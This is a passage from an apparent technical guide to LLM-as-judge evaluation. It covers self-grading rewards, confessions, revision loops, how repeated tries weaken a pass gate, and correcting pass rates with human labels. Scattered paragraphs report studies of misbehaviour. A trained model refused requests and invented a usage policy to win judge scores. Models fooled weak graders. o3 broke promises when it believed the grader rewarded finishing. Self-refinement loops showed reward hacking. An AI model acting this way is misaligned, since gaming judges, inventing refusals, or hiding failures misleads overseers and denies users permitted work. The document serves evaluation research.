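However, a model can use the report card without evaluating its own answer. If it usually gets "bad" on competition mathematics, it can predict "bad" for every competition problem. These predictions are enough to decide which questions to send to a larger model, but they don't distinguish good solutions from bad ones to the same kind of problem. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the weakest in the JudgeBench comparison, though Ashley and colleagues gave it the reference answers where a dataset had them.

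Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, had models grade answers they had already written. After each answer, the model gave itself whole-number scores from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scored the same answer, and training alternated between two phases. In the first, the model received this reward:

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (1 − average error / 9)²

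Quality is the average of GPT-5.4's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, converted to a range of 0 to 1. The average error is how far the model's five scores were from GPT-5.4's on average. An average error of one point makes the squared term 0.79, and one of four points makes it 0.31. A reply with missing or invalid scores got −1, however good the answer was.

In the second phase, the researchers replaced the model's scores with GPT-5.4's and trained the model to write those scores. They applied this training only to the score tokens, so that it wouldn't directly change how the model wrote answers.

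Fifteen rounds with 160 different prompts raised Qwen3-4B-Base's squared term on test questions from 0.63 to 0.73, which corresponds to a drop in average error from about 1.8 points to 1.3. A comparison method without the second phase reached 0.68 with about 5,000 prompts. The improvement also held when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the scoring.

The researchers conclude that most of the ability was present before training, because the untrained model already predicted scores better than chance. But random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. If GPT-5.4 gives most answers a 7, a model can get close by always predicting 7. The trained model stayed accurate for very high and very low scores, where the untrained one got worse, so it had learned to do more than predict the average score. All the reference labels came from language models, though, so a model trained this way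 could learn to miss the same errors as its judge.

### Rewarding an honest score

Ordinary training doesn't ensure honest self-reports. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In the most extreme of eight follow-up tests, the researchers continued training the same half-trained model ten times, and the resulting models admitted 11% to 88% of their failures.

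The instability extends beyond admissions of failure. When training gave no rule for using the phrase "Thanks for the question", its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Feng and colleagues' main results come from models with one to two billion parameters, but they suggest that an unchanged benchmark score is weak evidence that a new model version still reports its failures.

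In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model in three stages to write mathematical proofs, and part of its reward was for grading its own proofs accurately. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate judge model could easily find flaws.

First, mathematicians graded a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers trained a judge, which they call a verifier, to list each proof's faults and predict its grade. Its reward was:

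score reward = 1 − |predicted grade − expert grade|

This formula could reward a verifier for correctly predicting a 0 even if it invented the faults it listed. In the second stage, the researchers therefore trained another judge to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this judge's score raised the average quality of its critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the same judge, without making its grades less accurate.

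In the third stage, the model wrote a proof, then a critique of that proof and a grade. If both parts had the required format, its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × score reward × critique quality

The verifier now grades the proof, and the score reward measures how close the model's own grade is to the verifier's. The table shows the result, assuming critique quality is 1 when the model grades itself accurately and 0 when it doesn't.

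| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The reward is always higher for admitting a flaw than for hiding it. It is also always higher for a better proof than for an honest report on a worse one, so the model has no incentive to write bad proofs and then report their flaws.

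After training, the model wrote and refined 32 proofs for each of a set of olympiad problems. The proofs it graded highest got significantly better grades from the verifier than its average proof. This test could be misleading, because the proof-writing model started as a copy of the verifier and may miss the same errors. Mathematicians who assessed its best competition proofs provided stronger evidence. They found that on problems the model hadn't fully solved, it had usually identified the real faults. This goes beyond what Huang and colleagues found in 2023, although the model needed special training.

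### Confessions as structured self-reports

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another way to reward honesty. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, a system message asks it for a report with three parts:

- every instruction and goal that the answer should have satisfied
- an assessment of whether it satisfied each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls

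A separate model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task and then confesses keeps any reward from the cheating and also earns one for the confession. In one example, a model was asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences but got the counts wrong, then said in its confession that it had failed to follow the instruction.

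Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, not only those where the model misbehaved, so it is not a false pass rate. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of all cases, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess about one violation in five.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might confess even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution. Faking has the higher expected reward. In the confession, though, the model only has to describe the fake, which is easy to do and easy to check. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing honestly has a higher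 expected reward than trying to trick the judge again.

An experiment with word counts supported this. The researchers trained a model against a judge that counted badly. The model learned to write letters that fooled the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run and found little change when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to report a definite failure instead of saying it was unsure.

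Most of the remaining misses came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected. Rewarding honesty can't make a model flag an error it hasn't detected. If a model misread the report's enrollment figure as 420 patients, it can repeat 420 in its summary and honestly confirm that the number is correct.

### When checking is easier than producing

The case for self-grading is that checking is easier than producing. This is most plausible when someone has already pointed out a fault. Shao and colleagues found that confirming a reported fault in a proof is easier than finding faults from scratch, and Barak and colleagues make the same argument about confessions. One wrong number proves that a summary is bad, so a person can quickly check a `false` flag that comes with a specific suggestion. Checking a `true` flag takes longer because the person has to compare every claim in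 the summary with the report.

Two patches from Kaddour and colleagues' tests show when a second look helps. In the first, a model had to make a library website return an extra identifier. It added the identifier to a list of fields, and an ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to look for bugs read further in the code and found that another function would still leave the identifier out. It lowered the estimate to 25%, and the patch did fail.

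The second patch added a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, the agent gave it a 45% chance of success, because the biggest risk was not knowing the exact name of an internal setting without an outside reference. After reading the finished patch, a reviewer raised the estimate to 82% because the logic looked sound, but this patch failed too. Reading the patch had made the reviewer more confident without supplying the missing information. Another copy of the same model would probably lack the same information, but looking up the setting or running the browser could provide it.

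Judges have a similar problem with difficult questions, even when no document is missing. To choose between two solutions to a hard mathematics problem, a judge may have to solve much of the problem itself. This probably explains why older models do so much worse on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and why judges do better on JudgeBench as models improve at the subjects it tests.

Both kinds of error can occur in the trial summaries. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries give the wrong number of patients. In 12 of them, the model miscopied a number that the report states clearly. In the other eight, it confused the number of people screened with the number enrolled. If the same model rereads each summary against the report, it might catch 11 of the copying errors but only one of the confusions. It would then have caught 12 of the 20 faulty summaries, a true negative rate of 0.60.

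More rereading would probably catch the last copying error but few of the confusions, because the model would keep making the same mistake. The developer could do more by explaining in the prompt how screening differs from enrolment, or by taking the enrolment figure from the trial's registry entry and having code compare it with the summary.

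## Revising until the critique passes

If a critique points out that a summary gives the wrong patient number, a program can send the summary back to the writing model with the critique's suggestion, have the judge grade the new draft, and repeat until a draft passes. Each extra round gives the writing model another chance to fix the error, but the judge could also miss it in that round and pass a draft that is still wrong.

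### The loop and its settings

In Python, the loop looks like this:

```python
def summary_that_passes(report, max_tries=4):
    draft = write(report)
    for attempt in range(1, max_tries + 1):
        critique = judge(report, draft)
        if critique.passed:
            return draft, attempt
        if attempt < max_tries:
            draft = revise(report, draft, critique.suggestions)
    return None, max_tries        # nothing passed
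```

With a limit of four tries, the judge grades up to four drafts and the model revises up to three times. Anthropic's example has no limit, and its revision prompt includes every earlier draft but only the latest feedback. By the fourth draft, the prompt no longer includes the judge's reasons for rejecting the first, so the model may reintroduce an old fault. Adding a short list of earlier suggestions to the prompt makes this less likely.

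The judge should see the report and the draft, but not the reviser's account of what it changed. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) tested a repair loop on 36 faulty video clips, with up to four rounds per clip. When the judge also saw the agent's log, 72% of runs ended with the judge accepting a clip that was still faulty. The judge accepted many of these clips before the agent had attempted any repair. With the log hidden, 86% of runs ended with a properly repaired clip. In the summary loop, a note such as "I have corrected the patient number" could mislead the judge in the same way.

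A few rounds are usually enough. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) generated six drafts for each of 60 questions and applied different stopping rules to them. The average quality score was 0.700 for the first drafts and 0.670 for the sixth, a difference that could be due to chance. Waiting for the critic's approval saved no tokens, because the loop always ran to its limit. A rule that stopped once the meaning had barely changed for two rounds in a row used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But the model was small and the questions needed only short answers, so there was little for revision to improve. In one case, the answer to a yes-or-no question grew from 16 words to 162 in four rounds.

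*AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews telescope proposals, stops when a new draft is very similar to the last one and the score has changed by less than a point, or after three rounds. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) also recommends stopping once the text barely changes. These rules save money, but they shouldn't set the pass flag, because a summary can stop changing while it still contains an error, such as the figure of 420 patients.

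An earlier version is sometimes better than the last. In a test of repeated rewriting without a judge, *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Rajasekaran, who built Anthropic's web-design system, also sometimes preferred a middle version. So a program should save every draft with its critique.

If no draft passes within the allowed number of tries, the program can send the best draft to a person or publish nothing. If it has to return a draft, it should keep the pass flag set to `false` so that later steps don't treat the draft as one that passed.

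### Why repetition weakens the gate

Suppose the judge wrongly passes a bad summary 25% of the time, and the revisions never fix the patient number. The program holds the summary back only if the judge rejects it on every try. The chance of one rejection is 0.75, so the chance of four independent rejections is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The other 68% of the time, the bad summary gets through. For a false pass rate α and m tries:

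chance of getting through = 1 − (1 − α)^m

*Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that reliability figures for agents usually leave out the number of tries. If two teams use the same model and judge, but the first allows one try and the second allows ten, a fault that revision never fixes could get through 25% of the time for the first team and 94% for the second.

The formula assumes each verdict is independent. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same fault, 25% of the bad summaries get through however many tries there are. Most judges probably fall in between. The last column of the table assumes that the judge always misses the fault in 10% of bad summaries and has a one-in-six chance of missing it in each of the others, so the average miss rate on the first try is still 25%.

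| Tries | Independent verdicts | Same verdict every time | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| 4 | 68% | 25% | 57% |
| 10 | 94% | 25% | 85% |

To calculate the mixture, let p be the chance that the judge passes a particular bad summary on one try:

chance of getting through = 1 − average of (1 − p)^m over all bad summaries

For the same average false pass rate, this is never higher than the independent figure.

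Judges often repeat their judgments on identical text, as they did in Sunkavalli's essay tests, but a revision changes the text around the fault, so even a judge at temperature 0 gets new input each time. The reviser also responds to the critique. After an objection to "420 patients", it might write "420 patients, as the report states", which is just as wrong but may be more convincing. The false pass rate can then rise each round, which can make the true figure even higher than the formula gives.

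Revisions also fix faults. If each revision has a 50% chance of correcting the patient number, and a corrected number stays correct, the share of initially bad summaries published with the error falls from 68% to 39%. Even a perfect reviser couldn't get this below 25%, because the program publishes a quarter of the bad summaries after the first verdict, without revision.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that if each rejected draft is replaced with an independent one written from scratch, the share of bad outputs among those accepted doesn't depend on how many attempts it takes. If 20% of new drafts are bad, and the judge passes 25% of bad drafts and 94% of good ones, about 6% of the published summaries are bad, the same as for a gate with one attempt. If the program instead resubmits the same drafts up to four times without fixing any, about 15% are bad. In practice, new drafts from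 one model aren't fully independent. If a confusing table in the report caused the first mistake, the next draft may well repeat it.

New attempts can't make the judge more accurate either. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that kept writing programs until one passed a set of tests. Wrong programs that passed the tests capped accuracy, however many attempts the researchers allowed. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

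### The highest of several noisy scores

A program that returns the best-scored draft usually reports a score that is too high. A judge's score reflects the draft's quality plus some error, and the highest score tends to come from a draft with a lucky error. Suppose four drafts all deserve a 7, and the judge's scores vary around that with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.6, as in Yagubyan's repeated calls. If the errors follow a normal distribution:

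expected highest score = true quality + σ × m_N

Here m_N is the average maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. The program would therefore report about 7.6, on average, for a draft worth 7.

When the drafts differ in quality, the winner has usually earned part of its lead. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for this case:

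overstatement = σ × √(1 − λ) × m_N

The reliability λ is the share of score variation that comes from real differences in quality. With Yagubyan's figure of about 55%, the overstatement for four drafts falls from 0.6 points to 0.4.

Scoring the winner again in a new call removes this bias on average, because the new score has its own random error. Rescoring doesn't remove errors that the judge repeats. For example, a judge that adds a point for length can pick the wrong draft and will add the point again when it rescores that draft.

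The same problem affects Shrivastava's estimate of what a perfect stopping rule could achieve. Choosing the best of the six drafts for each question gave an average of 0.785, compared with 0.700 for first drafts. But the estimate uses the same noisy scores to choose the drafts and to compute the average, so part of the improvement is luck.

The bias can grow when a program keeps selecting on the same test set. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), models rewrote their own task instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. When the loops reused 16 questions, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The noise came from the choice of questions rather than from a judge, but a developer who keeps whichever summary prompt scores best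 on 16 reports runs the same risk. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### How much revision and selection help

Zhang and colleagues, who also compared putting the critique before and after the verdict, found that one revision raised scores in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points out of 100. Two small models answered 200 science and 200 medical questions, then revised their answers with guidance from one of two larger judges. The judge read each answer with its rubric and chose up to three pieces of general advice from a list of eight, such as checking the facts or covering every part of the question. In a separate call without the rubric, the judge turned this advice into specific feedback. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the revised answers.

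The judge and the final grader used the same rubric, so if it left out something important, neither the feedback nor the final grade would probably reflect the omission. The judges were much larger than the models they guided, and their feedback may have contained knowledge that the smaller models lacked. A model that critiques its own work doesn't have that advantage. There was also no comparison with a revision made without feedback.

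Zhang and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the program keeps the one the judge scores highest. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with forty. A different model graded the chosen answers, so these gains aren't inflated when the judge scores an answer too high by chance. However, that model again used the same rubric as the judge.

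In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found a much smaller benefit. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. Choosing its top-scoring answer captured only 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so at least two answers nearly always shared the top score. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same request.

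Zhang and colleagues' judges had a rubric for each question, which may explain part of the difference. On 7,000 pairs of answers, including some easy ones, Landesberg's judge captured 61.2% of the possible improvement when it compared the two answers directly, against 21.1% when it scored them separately. To choose between two saved drafts, a program can therefore have the judge compare them, once in each order.

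*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) compared revision based on a judge's critiques with unguided revision. AI agents drafted patents from technical reports, and a separate judge scored the drafts from 1 to 10 on five criteria. With little reasoning, scores rose from 5.43 to 6.71 by the fourth round when the agents revised from the judge's critiques. They rose to 6.33 when the agents were only asked to improve the draft, which was about 70% of the gain with critiques. With much more reasoning, scores rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with critiques and to 6.73 without them, so unguided revision achieved about half the gain.

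Feedback helps most when it names the faults in an answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models up to five turns on each of 1,000 problems. Without feedback, the proprietary reasoning models' scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. When the feedback listed the checklist items that an answer had failed, most of the large models scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points to reach 98.4%. The same checklist supplied both the feedback and the grade, so the scores with feedback show how well models follow precise instructions, whereas a judge in a real loop has to find the faults first.

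### When scores rise but quality doesn't

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged five rounds of edits to college application essays. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of edits. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising on only one criterion, grammar and punctuation.

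Shared context seems to have caused much of the gap. The gap appeared when the author and judge saw the same earlier rounds, and became too small to distinguish from chance when one saw more rounds than the other. A copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human scores. The gap was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, so these results don't show how large the problem is with current models.

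In the newer patent study, a patent attorney scored 22 of the drafts, and the judge's scores were 1.85 points higher on average. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83 for the quality of the figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what the patent protects. Raising the judge's score for the claims may therefore do little to improve them in an attorney's view. Koike-Akino and colleagues don't report whether the attorney preferred the revised drafts to the originals.

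Training a model against a judge can make the problem worse, because the model can learn what the judge rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to earn high scores from small judges and checked the results with a stronger judge. When the small judges didn't reason before scoring, the scores they gave kept rising while the stronger judge's scores began to fall.

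With reasoning judges, the stronger judge's scores rose too, partly because the trained model would refuse a request, invent a usage policy that banned it, and declare its refusal appropriate. This trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative-writing answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Models can also learn to act on what they believe a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty. They then gave the copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

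| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version sided with the grader much more. The experiment had no revision loop, but a reviser with this tendency might try to satisfy the judge even when the judge is wrong.

### Signs of trouble and outside checks

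If the program saves every draft, the loop's logs can show signs that scores and quality are diverging. Each sign below can also have harmless causes, so confirming the problem requires a check from outside the loop.

| Sign | Possible cause | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises but the text barely changes | Noise, or a judge that sees earlier rounds | Rescore the first and last drafts in new calls |
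| Drafts get longer every round | The judge rewards length | Ask a person to choose between the first and last drafts, without saying which is which |
| Many drafts pass only on a late try | Repeated chances at a false pass | Have a person review late passes separately from first-try passes |
| A disputed fact disappears or becomes vague | The reviser removed the target of the criticism | Use code to check that the required number is present and correct |
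| The draft says that it meets the criteria | The reviser is writing for the judge | Delete the claim and judge the draft again |

A second judge model is a weaker outside check than it may seem, because judges tend to miss the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth only about two independent judges.

A developer can test the whole loop by planting a known error. For example, they can change the patient number in 50 correct summaries, put each one into the loop as its first draft, and count how many come out with the wrong number. They should also run the unaltered summaries through the loop to measure how often revision damages a good draft.

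## Checking the judge against human labels

Planting wrong patient numbers in 50 summaries shows how well a loop catches that one error. To find out how the judge handles the errors that the writing model really makes, a developer needs people to label real outputs:

1. Draw outputs at random from real use.
2. Add bad outputs if the random sample contains too few.
3. Have at least two people pass or fail each output without seeing the critique.
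4. Measure how far the people agree with each other, and settle the cases where they don't.
5. Run the judge on the same outputs and compute its true positive rate (TPR), true negative rate (TNR) and kappa.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the judge's model, prompt or schema.

### Collecting the labels

Adding bad outputs from among the judge's rejections inflates the TNR, though that is the easiest place to find them. The judge in the first worked example caught 5 of 20 bad summaries. If the developer found 50 more bad summaries among its rejections, the judge would seem to have caught 55 of 70, a TNR of 0.79 instead of 0.25. Labeling more random outputs is better, as is using a source that doesn't depend on the judge, such as user complaints. Complaints may mostly concern obvious errors, so the developer should record where each output came from and compute the TNR separately for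 each source.

The people labelling the outputs shouldn't see the judge's critique, because someone who has been told that every figure matches may not check the figures. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, part of a Google course for web developers, allows a model to draft the labels for experts to correct. This is faster, but if the drafts come from the judge or a related model, any error the experts overlook becomes part of the reference labels and makes the judge look better than it is.

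The course sets a minimum kappa of 0.61 between experts before they test the judge, and attributes a lower figure to a vague rubric. That target can be hard to meet, since Haldar and Hockenmaier note that agreement between human raters often falls below the conventional thresholds. They also note that benchmarks don't record how consistently a person repeats their own labels. To check this, the course has a lone expert relabel a random 10% of the data a week later.

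Kappa also depends on the share of bad outputs in the sample. A judge with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60 has a kappa of 0.55 when half the outputs are bad and 0.17 when 1% are. A kappa from a sample with added bad outputs therefore isn't comparable with one from a random sample, whether it measures agreement between a judge and a human or between two humans.

Mistakes in the labels make a good judge look worse than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries are bad, and the human labelers wrongly pass two of them and wrongly fail four good ones. A perfect judge would then agree with only 18 of the 22 "bad" labels, for an apparent TNR of 0.82. Before concluding that the judge is wrong, the developer should have someone reread the cases where it disagrees with the labels and a sample of those where it agrees.

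### How many bad outputs are enough

The precision of the TNR depends on how many bad outputs the set contains, not how many good ones. The table shows the 95% range around a measured TNR of 0.60, and the lowest TNR still plausible at 95% confidence if the judge catches every bad output in the test.

| Bad outputs labelled | Range around a TNR of 0.60 | Lowest plausible TNR if the judge catches all | Random outputs to label if 5% are bad |
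|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.74 | 200 |
| 20 | 0.39 to 0.81 | 0.86 | 400 |
| 50 | 0.46 to 0.74 | 0.94 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.97 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.99 | 4,000 |

With ten bad outputs, a developer can't tell a judge that misses most errors from one that catches nearly all of them.

When failures are rare, even an accurate judge can be wrong about most of the messages it rejects. If one message in 10,000 is bad and the judge rejects 2% of good messages, it rejects about 200 good ones for every bad one. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI products for schools handle millions of messages a month. At first, only 0.6% of the judges' alerts were correct. The team chose a judge model for each of 21 checks, softened the rubrics, and raised an alert only if the judge failed the message on every repeated run.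 These changes brought the share of correct alerts to 49%.

The team also tested the judges on a synthetic set of egregious failures, and the judges caught all of them. That test doesn't measure how many subtler failures the judges miss. Softer rubrics and a rule that every run must agree would both tend to let more of those through.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

Once a developer knows the TPR and TNR, they can use them to correct the judge's pass rate on new outputs. The outputs that pass include most of the good ones and some of the bad ones:

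observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

The true rate is the share of outputs that people would pass. Solving for it gives:

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 new summaries, with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60:

(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the summaries are good, so the judge overstated the rate by seven points. With these values, it overstates any true rate below 89%. Above 89%, it understates the rate because the good summaries it wrongly fails outnumber the bad ones it wrongly passes.

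If the TNR comes from only 50 bad outputs, it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.74. Putting those two values into the formula gives true rates of 63% and 78%, a 15-point range that a developer would hide by reporting only 73%.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is the difference between the judge's pass rates for good and bad outputs. When it is near zero, the judge passes both at almost the same rate, so its overall pass rate barely depends on how many outputs are good. In the first worked example, the judge's TPR of 0.94 and TNR of 0.25 give a difference of only 0.19. The formula turns an observed pass rate of 90% into 80%, 80% into 27%, and 70% into −27%, which is impossible. Most of the judges in Jain and colleagues' study of student programs had a similar difference, so a small error in their measured rates would greatly change the corrected result.

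The formula also assumes that the judge's TPR and TNR are the same on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. Suppose the judge caught 80% of the labelled errors, which were mostly obvious, but catches only 40% of the subtler errors in new summaries. If 70% of the new summaries are good and the TPR is still 0.95, the judge passes 84.5% overall. Correcting this with the old TNR of 0.80 gives 86%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected figure.

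Comparing two models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 70% of each model's outputs are good, but the judge's TNR is 0.60 for model A and 0.80 for model B. With a TPR of 0.95 for both, the judge passes 78.5% of A's outputs and 72.5% of B's. Correcting both rates with a shared TNR of 0.70 gives 74.6% and 65.4%, which widens the false gap from six points to about nine. The difference in TNR is realistic, since judges can be much more lenient towards their own model's mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to justify using the same labelled set for several models, and to report the TPR, the TNR and TPR + TNR − 1, each with a confidence interval.

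### Intervals and the division of labelling work

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. The formula for the correction itself dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for imperfect diagnostic tests. The interval depends on the variance of the estimate:

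variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate on n new outputs, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people labelled. Judging more new outputs shrinks only the first term, and shrinking the other two requires more human labels. Dividing by the square of TPR + TNR − 1 makes the variance very large for a judge that barely separates good outputs from bad.

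For the 1,000 summaries, with labels for 50 bad and 100 good ones, the interval is 63% to 83%. It is wider than the earlier range of 63% to 78% because it also accounts for uncertainty about the TPR and the new sample. In simulations with a TNR of 0.7 and a TPR of 0.9, the researchers' 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the uncorrected pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

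They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The corrected win rates for six models were less biased than the raw ones, but their intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. In an example elsewhere in the paper, about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than ten points. The corrected rate there is zero and the interval can't go below zero, so 200 isn't a safe general target.

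The best way to divide the labelling depends on how often the judge makes each kind of error. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then using this ratio for the rest:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − TNR) / (1 − TPR)]

For the summaries, the ratio is 0.25 × √8 ≈ 0.71, so 150 labels would cover 62 bad outputs and 88 good ones. The rule assumes that both rates are close to 1, but the TNR here is 0.60. Minimising the variance directly gives about 69 bad and 81 good. Either way, the sample needs more bad outputs than the roughly 41 expected in a random draw of 150.

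### Prediction-powered inference and plain human labels

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, corrects the pass rate by its average error instead:

true rate = judge's rate on the new outputs + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled outputs)

If people pass 73% of a labelled random sample and the judge passes 80% of it, the correction is −7 points. This method works for scores as well as pass flags, and the formula stays stable when TPR + TNR is near 1. A developer could also ignore the judge and report the share of the labelled sample that people passed. The table compares the methods on the same example, with 150 randomly chosen outputs labelled by people and 1,000 others graded only by the judge.

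| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error | What must stay the same in new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 73% | ±7.1 points | the share of good outputs |
| Prediction-powered inference | 73% | ±6.5 points | the judge's average error |
| TPR and TNR correction | 73% | ±10.2 points | TPR and TNR |

The correction with TPR and TNR is the least precise of the three here. Lee and colleagues show that when TPR and TNR are equal, the correction beats human labels alone only if both are above about 0.85, and even then only for some true rates. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers.

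The correction can reuse the same labels for later batches, even if the share of bad outputs changes. If only half the summaries are good next month and the judge's TPR and TNR haven't changed, the judge would pass 67.5% of all the summaries. The correction would give the right answer, 50%, while prediction-powered inference with last month's labels would give 60% and last month's human labels alone would give 73%. So a developer who can label a random sample of the current batch should use prediction-powered inference or plain human labels, and one who has only old labels should use the correction.

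If the TPR and TNR vary with something measurable, such as output length, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping the outputs by it, correcting each group separately and averaging the results. This needs enough bad outputs in every group.

### When agreement indicates correctness

Labels are expensive, so a developer may instead trust a verdict whenever repeated calls or several judges agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement predicts correctness on questions with known answers. Fifty-three people in a university course ran GPT-4.1 models on four-option science questions and competition mathematics problems, sampling 50 answers per question in each run.

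The share of samples that gave the most common answer correlated positively but weakly with whether that answer was right, with coefficients from 0.20 to 0.59. The correlations were strongest on the mathematics problems, where answers run from 0 to 999 and samples rarely agree by chance. A pass flag has only two values, so agreement between samples is probably weaker evidence that the flag is correct.

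The most consistent model was not the most accurate. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the science results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of its results, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content for only 35% of questions.

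Models from different companies also agreed on wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of 46 science questions wrong, and on ten of them they chose the same wrong option. Chance would have produced about five such matches. Four models, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, all missed the same six questions, although a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys.

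The study tested models answering questions, not judging outputs, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reanalyses the data and notes two more limitations. Participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, so it cautions that differences between runs may come from the prompts. But Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and recorded versions, and GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did, but was no more accurate.

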